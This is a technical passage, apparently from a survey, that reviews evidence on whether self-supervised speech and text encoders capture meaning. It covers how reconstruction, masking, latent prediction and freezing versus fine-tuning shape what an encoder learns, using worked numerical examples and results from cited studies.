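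In *SpeechGLUE*, Ashihara, Moriya and colleagues (2023) converted a standard set of written language-understanding tasks into speech, using a single synthetic voice. They froze each speech model and trained only a small classifier on its output. HuBERT-Large averaged 64.9 across the tasks, compared with 45.9 for spectral features, 42.3 for an untrained network of the same size and 45.0 for strings of phonemes. It classified sentences as positive or negative with 81.0% accuracy, compared with 62.0% for the phoneme strings. Text models did better overall, especially at judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

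The comparison with phonemes is a weak control for sound. The classifier averaged its inputs over the whole sentence, so it lost their order. Given phonemes, it couldn't tell apart "cat", "act" and "tack", which contain the same three, let alone use their meanings. HuBERT's lead shows that its frames contain information about larger units such as words. Showing that they also contain meaning would require a bag-of-words control like Choi and colleagues'.

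More recent studies have also found grammatical structure, which goes beyond sound. *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models* (2025) tested analogies between singular and plural nouns and between verb forms, and found that wav2vec did best in layers 8 and 9. This result may partly reflect sound, because earlier work had found phonetic information to be strongest in the same layers, and all the inflected words ended in a form of the same sound. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) used a probe to reconstruct which words in a sentence depend on which. For models trained on speech, the reconstructions eventually matched the true grammatical structure better than a simple chain linking each word to the next. The opposite was true of a model trained on other kinds of sound.

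In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of information contributes to a model's vectors. They reversed the usual probe by predicting the vectors from several properties at once, including acoustics, phonemes, the speaker, grammar and the words themselves. They then left out one property at a time and measured how much less of the variance the remaining properties explained.

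The two methods can give very different impressions. In the Base version of wav2vec 2.0, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the phoneme with 70.3%, each in its best layer. Yet leaving out phonemes made the vectors harder to predict than leaving out the speaker did, so phonemes had more influence on the vectors.

Words and grammar each contributed separately to the vectors in wav2vec 2.0, but consistently less than in the text model BERT. Comparisons between kinds of information are uncertain because the result depends on how many numbers describe each kind. The study's word vectors also came from fastText, which builds them partly from spelling, so their contribution doesn't reflect meaning alone. Still, the finding fits both sides of the evidence. If information about words accounts for only a small part of the variation in a speech model's vectors, a probe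 may find it even though the distances between words mostly reflect something else.

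## What does pre-training by reconstruction teach an encoder?

Reconstruction pre-training teaches an encoder to keep whatever a decoder needs to rebuild the input, which means the letters of a written word or the sound of a recording. The task requires this surface form, so encoding it is a correct solution rather than a shortcut. The encoder will learn meaning only if meaning helps the decoder rebuild the input.

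The simplest model of this kind is an autoencoder. Its encoder f turns an input x into a vector, its decoder g turns the vector back into a copy of the input, and training reduces the average squared difference between the two:

L = E ‖g(f(x)) − x‖²

Here E is the average over the training examples. The vector is usually much smaller than the input, so the encoder has to leave something out.

### What the loss rewards

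Leaving out a feature adds that feature's variance to the error, so the loss rewards an encoder for keeping the features that vary most. Suppose each input consists of two uncorrelated numbers that average zero, a surface feature s with variance 9 and a meaning feature m with variance 1. The encoder has a single hidden unit, which computes

h = a·s + b·m, with a² + b² = 1

The decoder multiplies h by a to rebuild s and by b to rebuild m. The average error is then the total variance minus the variance of h:

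L = 10 − (9a² + b²)

| What the hidden unit keeps | a | b | Error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 90% |
| An equal mix | 0.71 | 0.71 | 5 | 50% |
| Meaning only | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10% |

The best encoder keeps the surface feature, which explains 90% of the variance, and loses the meaning. More data won't change this, because the best encoder depends only on the two variances.

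A second hidden unit would let the model encode both features, but it would still learn the meaning feature much later. If each feature has its own unit and the weights start small, the share u of a feature that the model can rebuild grows at a rate proportional to v·u·(1 − u), where v is the feature's variance. If both shares start at 1%, the model can rebuild only 1.7% of the meaning feature by the time it can rebuild half of the surface feature.

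Letters don't have a variance in this sense, but a text decoder usually gives each possible letter a probability and is trained with cross-entropy, so what matters is how much confusing two words adds to the loss. Suppose "dog", "dig" and "puppy" are equally common, and the decoder predicts each letter separately. If the encoder gives "dog" and "dig" the same vector, the decoder can predict the d and the g with certainty but can only give "o" and "i" even odds, which adds 1 bit to the loss. If "dog" shares its vector with "puppy" instead, the odds are even in all five positions (counting the two blanks after "dog"), which adds 5 bits. An encoder that can't give every word its own vector therefore minimizes the loss by confusing words with similar spellings.

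A decoder that writes the letters in order, basing each on the ones before it, has a loss of only 1 bit with either pairing, because the choice between "d" and "p" determines the rest of the word. Its loss therefore doesn't favor one pairing over the other. Neither decoder's loss favors putting "dog" near "puppy".

### Three failures on photographs

The best evidence that this matters in practice comes from images. In *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, Balestriero and LeCun (2024) found three reasons why autoencoders can produce convincing copies of photographs while their vectors work poorly for recognising what the photographs show.

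Balestriero and LeCun call reconstruction misaligned with recognition, because the features most useful for reconstructing an image are the least useful for recognizing what it shows. The best linear autoencoder keeps the directions in which the training images vary most. The researchers filtered the small photographs in TinyImagenet to keep only these directions, up to 90% of the pixel variance, and trained a classifier on the result. It got 45% of test images right. When they instead kept only the directions with the least variance, which accounted for 20% of the total and overlapped slightly with the first set, accuracy was 55%. The mismatch was small for pictures without backgrounds, and it grew with more complicated backgrounds, more classes and higher resolution.

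They also call the problem ill-conditioned, because the encoder learns the useful features last. In several deep autoencoders, the error fell quickly in the high-variance directions and exponentially more slowly in the others, as in the two-unit example, so the copies look good long before the vectors are very useful. This could explain why the vectors of masked autoencoders, which learn to fill in hidden parts of an image, are still improving after 1,600 passes through ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

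Finally, the problem is ill-posed, because very different encoders can reach the same reconstruction error. Balestriero and LeCun trained pairs of identical autoencoders on photographs of ten kinds of object, and also trained one of each pair to classify the objects from its vectors. The extra task didn't change the reconstruction error on training or test images, but at a given error, classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90%. So a developer can't tell from the reconstruction error whether an encoder has learned anything useful. Robinson and colleagues found much the same for the contrastive loss. The experiment also shows that an encoder can learn useful features while learning to reconstruct, if its vectors are large enough to hold them, but training on reconstruction alone does little to produce those features.

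Most of this probably carries over to speech audio. Waveforms and spectral features vary just as pixels do, and loudness, background noise and the speaker's voice can account for much of that variance.

In one respect, learning meaning by reconstruction is harder from text than from images. A photograph of a dog contains plenty of evidence that it shows a dog, even if much of it is in low-variance detail, while the letters d, o and g contain almost no evidence of what the word means. An autoencoder trained on isolated words could never learn that "dog" and "puppy" are related, regardless of its size or training time, because nothing in its training data connects them. Related words appear in similar contexts, so an autoencoder trained on sentences at least has evidence to learn from.

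### Masking and noise

Developers often damage the input and train the model to rebuild the original. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, at least in linear models, adding Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction does not change how well the resulting representation supports any recognition task, but masking parts of the input can improve it.

A slightly larger version of the earlier example shows why. Suppose the surface feature has variance 9 and appears in one entry of the input, while the meaning feature has variance 1 and appears in six entries, so the total variance is 15. The table shows how much of this variance a single hidden unit can explain by keeping one feature or the other.

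| Damage to the input | Keeping surface | Keeping meaning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Gaussian noise of variance 1 on every entry | 8.1 | 5.1 |
| Each entry hidden half the time | 4.5 | 5.1 |

Noise makes both features harder to reconstruct, but the surface feature remains the more valuable one to keep, and stronger noise would not change this. Masking halves the value of the surface feature because the other entries contain no information about it. The meaning feature loses less value because the model can usually recover it from one of the other five entries, so with masking the best encoder keeps the meaning feature.

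Masking thus favours features spread over many parts of the input, whether or not they are useful. In Balestriero and LeCun's calculations, masking helped with the varied photographs in CIFAR-100. Except when the masks were single pixels, it did harm with handwritten Arabic digits, where reconstruction and recognition were already well aligned. The best mask size also differed between datasets, so a developer who doesn't know the eventual task can't easily choose one.

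With text, the choice of what to hide probably determines what the encoder learns. An encoder can learn to restore the missing letter in "walk_ng" just by learning English spelling. Restoring the missing word in "the vet bandaged the ___'s paw" requires learning what kinds of things have paws, because spelling doesn't help. HuBERT's short gaps are more like the missing letter than the missing word.

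### Speech codecs

Speech codecs come closest to a direct test of reconstruction on speech. A codec's encoder turns each short stretch of audio into a vector, which is then replaced with the nearest entry in a codebook, a learned list of vectors. A second codebook approximates the remaining error, and further codebooks add more detail.

Shi and colleagues tested four codecs that are trained differently. EnCodec and DAC learn only to rebuild audio, with additional losses that make the result sound natural. MIMI also learns by distillation, in which one model copies another's outputs. Its first codebook is trained to match the vectors of WavLM, one of the self-supervised models that Choi and colleagues tested. MIMO learns both to rebuild audio and to help a language model transcribe speech.

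The researchers measured the distances between synonyms, near-homophones and random pairs of words as they added codebooks one at a time. From the early or middle codebooks onwards, synonyms in EnCodec and DAC were often as far apart as random pairs, and sometimes further apart. This is what we would expect if representing meaning doesn't help an encoder reconstruct audio. The distances between near-homophones also approached those between random pairs in the later codebooks. This may be a result of the design, since the later codebooks add details specific to each recording, which push every pair apart.

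Distillation from WavLM mostly added information about sound. To check this, Shi and colleagues measured the width of the airway at 120 points between the lips and the larynx in magnetic resonance images of people speaking, then correlated these widths with the vectors of the codec MIMI. MIMI's first codebook, which developers often call "semantic", contained a lot of information about the movements that produce speech. This is unsurprising, because MIMI copies WavLM, which itself places near-homophones closer together than synonyms.

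Shi and colleagues also tested whether MIMI's and MIMO's vectors for spoken words match the vectors for the same words in text. They used centered kernel alignment, which measures whether words that are similar in one set of vectors are also similar in the other. A perfect match scores 1. MIMI scored 0.329 and MIMO 0.122. Because two sets of vectors can score above zero by chance, the researchers also scored shuffled pairs. The true pairs scored only 0.087 higher than the shuffled ones for MIMI and 0.054 higher for MIMO.

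The alignment with text is clearly weak, but it is hard to say how weak, because the study includes no codec that is known to be well aligned. The study also tested words cut out of their sentences, which may hide some of what the models can do. Still, MIMO did no better than MIMI even though its training included transcripts, possibly because a model can learn to transcribe "dog" without learning that a dog is like a puppy.

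### Autoencoders for sentences

In 2016, Bowman and colleagues proposed a variational autoencoder for sentences. They hoped the vector for each sentence would store general properties such as topic and style. This type of autoencoder adds random noise to the vector and limits how much information it can contain. The decoder generates the sentence one word at a time, using the vector and the words it has already generated.

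Bosc and Vincent (2020), in *Do sequence-to-sequence VAEs learn global features of sentences?*, tested whether the encoder's vector captures global features such as topic. They compared the decoder's error at each position in a sentence with that of an ordinary language model, which has no such vector. Most of the improvement was in the first few words and near the end, where the vector removed up to about half of the error. A vector that described the topic should have helped a little everywhere. The encoder had mainly stored how the sentence begins and how long it is.

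Bosc and Vincent suggest that this happens because the decoder has no earlier words to use when it predicts the first ones. Its errors on the first words are therefore large early in training and dominate the updates to the encoder. Bosc and Vincent didn't test this explanation directly, but it agrees with the worked example, in which the encoder keeps whatever reduces the error most. A character autoencoder with the same kind of decoder might store the first letters of a word for the same reason.

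The harm this does depends on the text. In one collection of news articles, the first words often name a country, a company or a team. A classifier that used only the first three words of each article achieved 81% of the score of one that used every word. In a collection of questions from Yahoo, the figure was 30%.

The researchers also tried models that ignore word order. One had a decoder that outputs a single set of word probabilities for the whole sentence, so the first word is no more important than any other. They trained an encoder with this decoder, froze the encoder, and gave it an ordinary decoder. On the Yahoo questions, the resulting model reproduced the first word 38% of the time, compared with 57% to 59% for the standard versions. An encoder that ignored word order raised the score for predicting a question's topic from 37.2 to 42.6 out of 100. On the news articles, the changes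 made almost no difference, as expected if the first words already indicate the topic.

### Adding reconstruction to translation

Duquenne, Schwenk and Sagot (2023), in *SONAR*, measured more directly what reconstruction does to the arrangement of vectors. SONAR is an encoder that represents a sentence in any of 200 languages as a single vector. Its developers started from a translation model and continued training it with several combinations of losses:

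- translation, in which a decoder turns the vector into a sentence in another language
- plain reconstruction, in which the decoder rebuilds the original sentence
- denoising, in which it rebuilds the sentence from a damaged copy
- a distance loss, which pulls the vectors of a sentence and its translation together

They tested each encoder by checking whether the vector closest to a sentence's own was that of its English translation. In the harder version, the candidates included altered copies of the correct translation, for example with a different name or number. Like "accept" and "except", the correct translation and an altered copy have nearly the same form but different meanings. The table also gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well the model could reproduce its input.

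| Training losses | Reproducing the input | Search errors | Search errors, harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 28.6 | 1.3% | 19.6% |
| Translation and reconstruction | 94.6 | 15.9% | 65.7% |
| Translation and some denoising | 41.6 | 2.6% | 26.2% |
| Translation and distance | 27.2 | 1.3% | 14.3% |
| Translation, distance and a little denoising | 32.4 | 1.4% | 15.2% |

Adding plain reconstruction to the training made the decoder's copies of sentences nearly perfect but more than tripled the errors on the harder test. A decoder that only has to translate can use the same vector for a French sentence and its Spanish equivalent. To reproduce each sentence exactly, it also needs information about the language and wording, so the encoder has to give the two sentences different vectors. Duquenne and colleagues note that reconstruction was much easier to learn than translation and seems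 to have dominated the training.

Denoising did far less harm, but partly because its loss had only a tenth of the weight. The table therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from corrupting the input. In the final version, the developers reduced the weight to a hundredth and kept denoising because it improved both translation and copying. Denoising may also have helped prevent collapse, since the distance loss alone would be lowest if every sentence had the same vector.

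### When nearby vectors have nothing in common

Reconstruction doesn't always arrange vectors by form either. In *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder to compress each chunk of four tokens into one vector, so that a language model could predict a whole chunk at a time. Vectors of ten numbers were enough to recover more than 99.9% of the tokens. But the researchers found it practically impossible to train a language model on these vectors, because a small error in a predicted vector could make the decoder produce a completely unrelated chunk.

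Reconstruction is ill-posed if nothing disturbs the vectors, because the encoder only has to give each chunk a different vector, and it doesn't matter which chunks have similar ones. Shao and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the vectors, deleting 15% of their entries during training and hiding 15% of the input tokens. They also increased the vector's length to 128 numbers. The decoder then recovered more than 99.9% of the tokens despite substantial noise.

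Noise in the vectors sometimes makes the decoder mistake one chunk for another nearby, so the training loss depends on which chunks the encoder places close together. The decoder predicts the four tokens in parallel, so the loss from confusing two chunks is smallest when they share most of their tokens. Noise should therefore encourage the encoder to group chunks by form, as in the example of "dog" and "dig". Shao and colleagues expected hidden tokens to add information about meaning instead, because the encoder has to infer them from the rest of the chunk. They didn't report a test of this when describing the autoencoder, and four tokens provide little context.

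### Predicting vectors instead of the input

In latent prediction, the model predicts the representation of a hidden or later part of the input, so it doesn't have to rebuild every detail. I-JEPA, the best-known example for images, uses one encoder to process the visible parts of a picture. A small network then uses that encoder's output to predict the vectors that a second encoder produces for the hidden parts. The second encoder's weights are a running average of the first's. If a hidden part shows grass and neither encoder represents its exact texture, the model doesn't have to predict that texture.

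According to *A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026), models that predict hidden pixels typically learn less abstract features than models that match or predict vectors. But *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) found that this depends on the mask. Xie and Alanwar trained models to predict either pixels or vectors from photographs of 100 kinds of object, then tested them with a linear probe.

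| What the mask hides | Accuracy, predicting pixels | Accuracy, predicting vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Patches scattered at random | 55.1% | 40.8% |
| Thin horizontal strips | 52.9% | 40.3% |
| Four large blocks | 59.8% | 64.3% |

Predicting vectors worked better with large blocks and much worse with scattered patches or strips, even though the masks hid the same total area. A model can fill in a small gap by continuing the colours around it, so the encoder has little need to recognise the object. Predicting vectors makes this problem worse because the encoder also determines its own targets, and they are easy to predict if it represents only local colour. When Xie and Alanwar used targets from a frozen encoder, which can't adapt in this way, the gap between random and block masks shrank from 19 points to 1.5.

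They mention that earlier researchers had little success applying the I-JEPA recipe to spectrograms, which are pictures of sound, and that their own explanation failed on a third kind of data besides images and video. Large masks may therefore not have the same effect on speech. Also, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT already predict vectors or clusters instead of raw audio, but they still group words by sound. Their targets come from short stretches of sound, so leaving out the raw waveform doesn't remove the emphasis on form.

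*Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction* (Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares when reconstruction and joint embedding are preferable. Joint embedding gives similar vectors to two altered versions of an input, as contrastive learning does. The inputs contain useful and irrelevant features, and the developer can randomly disturb the irrelevant ones during training. For linear models with unlimited data, the paper calculates how strong the disturbance must be for the encoder to ignore the irrelevant features.

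Applied to the first example, with meaning as the useful feature and no other changes to the input, their formulas reduce to

reconstruction: α² > 9/1 − 1 = 8
joint embedding: α² > 0

where α² is the variance of the disturbance divided by the variance of the surface feature. Reconstruction needs a disturbance with more than eight times the surface feature's own variance. For joint embedding, any disturbance is enough, because it only asks whether a feature stays the same in both versions and not how much it varies.

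But the developer has to know which features of the input to change. In speech, it is easy to vary the voice or the background noise without changing the word. To learn to ignore form, though, an encoder would need examples in which a word is replaced by a synonym, and random changes to the input won't produce those.

Even without a disturbance, theory says something about which features latent prediction keeps. Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026), in *Predictive Closure*, proved that, under certain conditions, it favours the set of features whose present values reveal the most about the same set's next values:

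choose S to maximise I(S now; S next)

Here I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The encoder can hold only limited information. A feature can belong to the best set even if its own future is unpredictable. For example, a traffic light's colour may change at random, but it helps predict whether a cyclist will stop.

A word might qualify in the same way, because it is often hard to predict but helps predict the words that follow. But latent prediction also has shortcuts, since features that never change are perfectly predictable. Levy and colleagues cite an experiment in which a small fixed pattern, added to every frame of a sequence, took over most of the representation. A speaker's voice stays roughly constant throughout a recording, so a speech encoder might devote much of its capacity to the voice.

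### The case for reconstruction

The main advantage of reconstruction is that it prevents complete collapse. If an encoder gives every input the same vector, the decoder can do no better than output the average, so the error equals the total variance. In the first example that would be 10, compared with 1 for the best encoder. In latent prediction, such an encoder makes its own targets trivially easy to predict, so developers have to add safeguards. *LeJEPA* (2025) compares designing these safeguards to a game of Whac-A-Mole and criticises them as sensitive to settings and poorly understood.

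Some developers combine the two approaches. In *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026), the model predicts the hidden layers of a running-average copy of itself. These layers are more abstract than pixels but less abstract than the final output. Training became unstable when the targets came from deeper layers, so more abstract targets seem to make training less reliable.

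Reconstruction also needs only raw text or audio, without labels, translations or matched pairs. Van Assel and colleagues found that when the irrelevant features are weak, developers can choose disturbances less carefully for reconstruction than for joint embedding. The opposite holds when those features are strong. When the researchers increased blur, noise and pixelation in photographs from mild to severe, the accuracy of a masked autoencoder fell by an average of 25.1%, compared with 10.5% and 12.4% for two joint-embedding models. For words, whether spelling is relevant depends on the task. Spelling is the useful feature for correcting typos, so reconstruction is a sensible choice for that task, but spelling is a strong irrelevant feature for finding synonyms.

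A reconstruction-trained encoder can also be a good starting point for further training. Balestriero and LeCun report that masked autoencoders classify about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly when further training changes only a classifier on top of the encoder's fixed vectors, and 84% when it also changes the encoder's weights. The vectors evidently preserve information that further training can bring out, and a developer who freezes the encoder loses much of that benefit.

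## Should the encoder be frozen or trained further?

Freezing an encoder means holding its weights fixed while other parts of the model learn. This works well if the encoder's vectors already contain the information the task needs. Training the encoder further can strengthen that information, as in masked autoencoders, but it can also damage abilities that the new training data doesn't exercise. In the most relevant experiment on spoken words, the designs that captured the most meaning kept the sound encoder frozen.

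### Where the gradient goes

To update a model, the training software computes a gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would affect the error. It works backwards from the output. The encoder usually comes first in the model, so if it is frozen, the software can stop once it has covered the head, meaning the parts after the encoder. The head may be a single layer or a whole language model.

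| Design | What training changes | Possible gain | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, trained head | The head | Cheap training, and the encoder keeps its abilities | Anything missing from the encoder's vectors |
| Frozen encoder, clustered output | The part that uses the cluster labels | Words with similar vectors can get unrelated labels | Differences within a cluster |
| Partly frozen encoder | The head and a small part of the encoder | Some adaptation with less risk | Adaptation that the frozen layers would have needed |
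| Fully trained from a pre-trained start | Everything | The encoder adapts to the task | Abilities that the new data doesn't exercise |
| Trained from scratch | Everything, from random weights | No inherited preference for sound or spelling | Everything that pre-training would have taught |

Clustering blocks the gradient even if the encoder isn't frozen. A tiny change to a vector almost never changes which cluster is nearest, so the gradient is zero nearly everywhere and the encoder gets no training signal from it.

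Zolkepli (2026), in *Low Language Transfer Speech-to-Text*, measured how much pre-training helps when data is scarce. He trained speech recognisers on 82 hours of speech in 50 languages and scored them by character error rate, the edit distance between the model's transcript and the correct one, divided by the length of the correct one. Models that started from random weights had error rates 60 to 77 percentage points higher than pre-trained models of the same design. Training all the weights of a pre-trained model raised the error rate on English, Spanish, French and German by 5.7 points for the median model. Training small added matrices instead, with about 4% as many weights as the model, came within 1.1 points of the error rate from full training. On two of three models, it also did less harm to performance on languages the model could already transcribe.

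### What a head can recover

A head can't restore information that the encoder has discarded. Let M be the meaning of a word, X the recording, Z the frozen encoder's vector and Y the head's output. The head gets only Z, and the encoder gets only X, so

I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; Z) ≤ I(M; X)

where I is mutual information. Information theorists call this the data-processing inequality. If an encoder gives "dog" and "dig" exactly the same vector, no head can tell them apart, however large it is or however long it trains.

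But a head can amplify information that is present and faint. Suppose that a frozen encoder gives each word three numbers. The first two reflect spelling, as in the earlier form-ordered example, and the third is 0.1 for animals and −0.1 for everything else:

dog = (4, 3, 0.1), dig = (3, 4, −0.1), puppy = (−3, 4, 0.1)

The cosine similarity is 0.96 for "dog" and "dig" and 0.00 for "dog" and "puppy". A head that multiplies the third entry by 100 changes these to −0.61 and 0.80, so "dog" is now closer to "puppy" than to "dig". If the third entry also varied randomly by about 0.1 between recordings, the head would amplify that variation by the same factor, and "dog" would often end up closer to "dig" again.

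For single words, the inequality is a weaker limit than it seems. Once a listener has identified a word, its sound gives no further information about its meaning, except in cases like "steal" and "steel". A vector that identifies the word therefore contains almost all the information about meaning that an isolated recording can provide, even if the distances between vectors depend only on sound. Huo and Dunbar's probe showed that the vectors of speech models usually do identify the word. The harder problem is training the head, which needs examples of each word to learn its meaning and must be complex enough to treat "dog" and "dig" differently.

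Zolkepli's results suggest how much the head's complexity matters, although his task was transcription. Qwen3-ASR 0.6B, a recogniser whose decoder can attend to the whole recording, had an error rate of 18.2% with everything trained and 21.0% with its encoder frozen. A single linear layer on top of w2v-BERT, a frozen self-supervised encoder, had an error rate of 77.6%. When the encoder was also trained, and training ran longer, the error rate fell below 13.5%. Comparing the two frozen encoders doesn't isolate the effect of the head, because only Qwen3-ASR's had already learned from transcripts.

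A head can also do better if it uses more than the encoder's last layer. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) describes the usual test of frozen speech encoders, in which a light head learns a weighted sum of all the layers. This helps because information about words tends to be strongest in the middle layers, as Pasad and colleagues found. By the data-processing inequality, the last layer can't contain more of that information than the layers it is computed from.

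### From vectors for sound to vectors for meaning

Jacobs and Kamper (2023) compared several of these designs in *Leveraging Multilingual Transfer for Unsupervised Semantic Acoustic Word Embeddings*. The task was to learn vectors that reflect the meanings of spoken English words, using recordings without transcripts.

Jacobs and Kamper started with an encoder of word sounds, which they trained with a method described in *Improved acoustic word embeddings for zero-resource languages using multilingual transfer* (Kamper, Matusevych and Goldwater, 2020). The encoder turns one recording of a word into a vector, and a decoder uses the vector to produce a different recording of the same word. The two recordings often come from different speakers, so the encoder should learn to keep the sounds of the word and drop the voice. It doesn't drop the voice completely, and Kamper and his colleagues found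 more information about the speaker in these vectors than in those of two other models. Jacobs and Kamper trained the encoder on 300,000 pairs of recordings in Italian, Dutch, Russian and Czech, and none in English.

The English data consisted of 40,000 spoken captions for photographs. The researchers trained on 30,000 of the captions and did not use the photographs. The captions cover a narrow range of subjects, such as dogs, children and sports, so the same ideas come up often. The researchers knew where each word began and ended but treated its identity as unknown. They paired each word with the three words before it and the three after it, which gave about two million pairs.

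They tested five models:

- Speech2Vec, trained from scratch (they wrote their own version because of the doubts about the original)
- a contrastive model trained from scratch, which learns to give a word and its neighbour similar vectors and to give 20 words from elsewhere different ones
- the same contrastive model starting from the weights of the sound encoder, with the first two of its three layers frozen
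- a projection, in which the whole sound encoder is frozen and a new two-layer network learns from its vectors with the contrastive loss
- a clustering model, in which the sound encoder is also frozen and a version of Word2Vec called Skipgram learns from clusters of its vectors

To score a model, they computed the similarity of many pairs of words and correlated the ranking with the ranking from a text model trained on the captions' transcripts. The table gives the correlations multiplied by 100. In the first column, each word's vector comes from one randomly chosen recording, and in the second, it is the average of the vectors from all recordings of the word.

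| Model | One recording | Average of recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Speech2Vec, from scratch | 7.2 | 21.3 |
| Contrastive, from scratch | 4.6 | 25.9 |
| Contrastive, pre-trained start, partly frozen | 6.1 | 24.5 |
| Frozen sound encoder with projection | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| Frozen sound encoder with clusters and Skipgram | 35.9 | 41.7 |

All of these models, even those "from scratch", used a frozen encoder, because they took their input from a fixed layer of the multilingual speech model XLSR. Every score was lower with simple spectral features instead, and the clustering model's score for one recording fell to 18.0.

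The sound encoder on its own scored 0.6 for one recording and −0.1 for averages. The distances between its vectors were unrelated to meaning, yet the two best models depended on it. This fits the argument that a head can learn a word's meaning from context as long as the vector identifies the word.

### Why clusters may help

The clustering model sorts the sound encoder's vectors into 5,000 clusters, compared with 6,307 different words in the data. Ideally each cluster would hold the recordings of one word. The model then describes each recording by how close it is to every cluster:

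v_k = exp(−d_k / σ²) / Σ exp(−d_j / σ²)

Here d_k is the distance to the centre of cluster k, the sum runs over all the clusters, and σ controls how quickly the weights fall off. (Jacobs and Kamper print cosine similarity in place of distance, which would give the furthest clusters the most weight, so this is presumably a slip.) Skipgram has a table with one learned row W_k per cluster, and the word's final vector is the weighted sum

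z = Σ v_k W_k

Training adjusts the table so that z helps predict the cluster weights of the neighbouring words, and the sound encoder stays as it was.

Clustering gives the model something close to a lookup table. "Dog" and "dig" may have similar sound vectors, but if they fall into different clusters they get separate rows, and training can change one without changing the other. A projection computes both outputs with the same weights, so it may have trouble mapping similar inputs to very different outputs, as Jozefowicz and colleagues found when they built output vectors from letters. That would explain why the clustering model scored almost twice as high as the projection, but no experiment has tested this directly.

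The weights v also matter. When Jacobs and Kamper assigned each recording to a single cluster, the results were very poor. In *Multilingual Acoustic Word Embeddings For Zero-Resource Languages*, Jacobs (2023) attributes this to recordings of one word ending up in several clusters. In his example, a recording that lies between two clusters gets weights of 0.45 and 0.43. A single label would discard the second weight, and with it the evidence that the two clusters may contain the same word.

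Sound still had some influence even in the best model. The nearest neighbours of "swimming" included "zooms" and "swings", apparently because both sound like "swims".

### How much of the gain comes from freezing?

The models differ in their losses, networks and training targets as well as in what is frozen, so the table can't show that freezing caused the improvement. The fairest comparison is between the projection and the contrastive model that started from pre-trained weights, because they share a sound encoder and a loss. The projection scored 18.3 and the contrastive model scored 6.1. But the projection also had two new trainable layers, and most of the contrastive model was frozen too. Training the projection and the sound encoder together would be a cleaner test.

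Part of the clustering model's lead over the contrastive model has little to do with meaning. Averaging many recordings of a word cancels out differences in voice and pronunciation. This raised the contrastive model's score from 4.6 to 25.9 but the clustering model's only from 35.9 to 41.7, which cut the lead from 31 points to 16. If a frozen encoder already ignores most differences between voices, the later stage doesn't have to learn to ignore them.

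The later stage would also struggle to learn to ignore the speaker's voice. Jacobs points out that a word and its neighbours in a caption come from the same speaker, so Speech2Vec's training does not push it to do so. The contrastive model may even learn to rely on the voice. If the 20 other words mostly come from other speakers, the model can pick out the true neighbour by the speaker's voice without learning which words occur together.

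Jacobs and Kamper also tested their vectors in a search engine. A user supplies a recording of one of 67 keywords, and the system ranks 1,000 captions it has not trained on. Five people had judged which keywords were relevant to each caption. At first, 92.8% of the sound encoder's top ten results were relevant, compared with 88.2% of the clustering model's. The sound encoder did better because a caption that contains the keyword counts as relevant. The researchers then masked every exact occurrence of the keyword.

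| Vectors | Relevant results in the top ten | Equal error rate | Correlation with number of judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 9.2% | 50.0% | 5.4 |
| Sound encoder | 21.5% | 46.1% | 6.4 |
| Clusters and Skipgram | 29.9% | 32.3% | 22.9 |

The equal error rate is the error rate at the cut-off where the system rejects relevant captions as often as it accepts irrelevant ones. By that measure, the sound encoder performed close to chance. Its top ten results were better than random, perhaps because the masking left in related forms such as "swims" for "swimming". The clustering model was clearly better, but seven in ten of its top results were irrelevant.

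### When further training distorts an encoder

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains how training a good encoder further can make it worse. The basic reason is that training changes the encoder's responses only to the kinds of input in the new data, while the head adapts to the changed responses.

Suppose, for example, that the correct output is x₁ + x₂ and that the pre-trained encoder computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, which is already correct. The head multiplies the encoder's output by v, which starts at 0, and x₂ = 0 in all the new training examples.

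If the encoder is frozen, the head learns v = 1, and the model is right for every input. If the encoder and head train together, v and b₁ change until their product is 1. With small steps, v ends at about 0.79 and b₁ at about 1.27. The training error is then zero, but b₂ is still 1 because none of the training examples affected it. For the input (0, 1), the model's output is 0.79 instead of 1.

The remedy is to train the head first with the encoder frozen, and then train both together. In the example, v reaches 1 in the first stage, so no error remains to distort the encoder in the second. Kumar and colleagues tested this on photographs, using pre-trained encoders. Some test images resembled the new training data, and others differed from it. In one case, the training images of bears showed black bears and sloth bears, while the unfamiliar test images showed brown bears and polar bears.

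| Method | Familiar kinds of image | Unfamiliar kinds of image |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen, head trained | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Everything trained at once | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The encoders changed as the theory predicts. On the animal photographs, ordinary fine-tuning moved the vectors of familiar images slightly further than those of unfamiliar ones, and training the head first made both shifts about twenty times smaller. Fine-tuning with early stopping was still less accurate on the unfamiliar images than using a frozen encoder (61.3% compared with 67.1%), even when the researchers used those same test images to choose the stopping point.

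If the same happens with words, training an encoder to put "dog" near "puppy" may leave "hound" where it was. The encoder would then seem to have learned meaning if it were tested only on words from the new training data.

Freezing is the better choice only if the pre-trained vectors are good. When Kumar and colleagues used a weaker encoder, fine-tuning beat freezing on both familiar images (96% to 92%) and unfamiliar ones (71% to 66%). An encoder that groups words by sound is arguably weak for a task about meaning, so this exception may be more relevant here. Jacobs and Kamper's results seem to favor freezing, but their best model used the sound vectors mainly to tell words apart, which the vectors were good for. It didn't rely on the distances between them to represent meaning.

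### Retraining only the last layer

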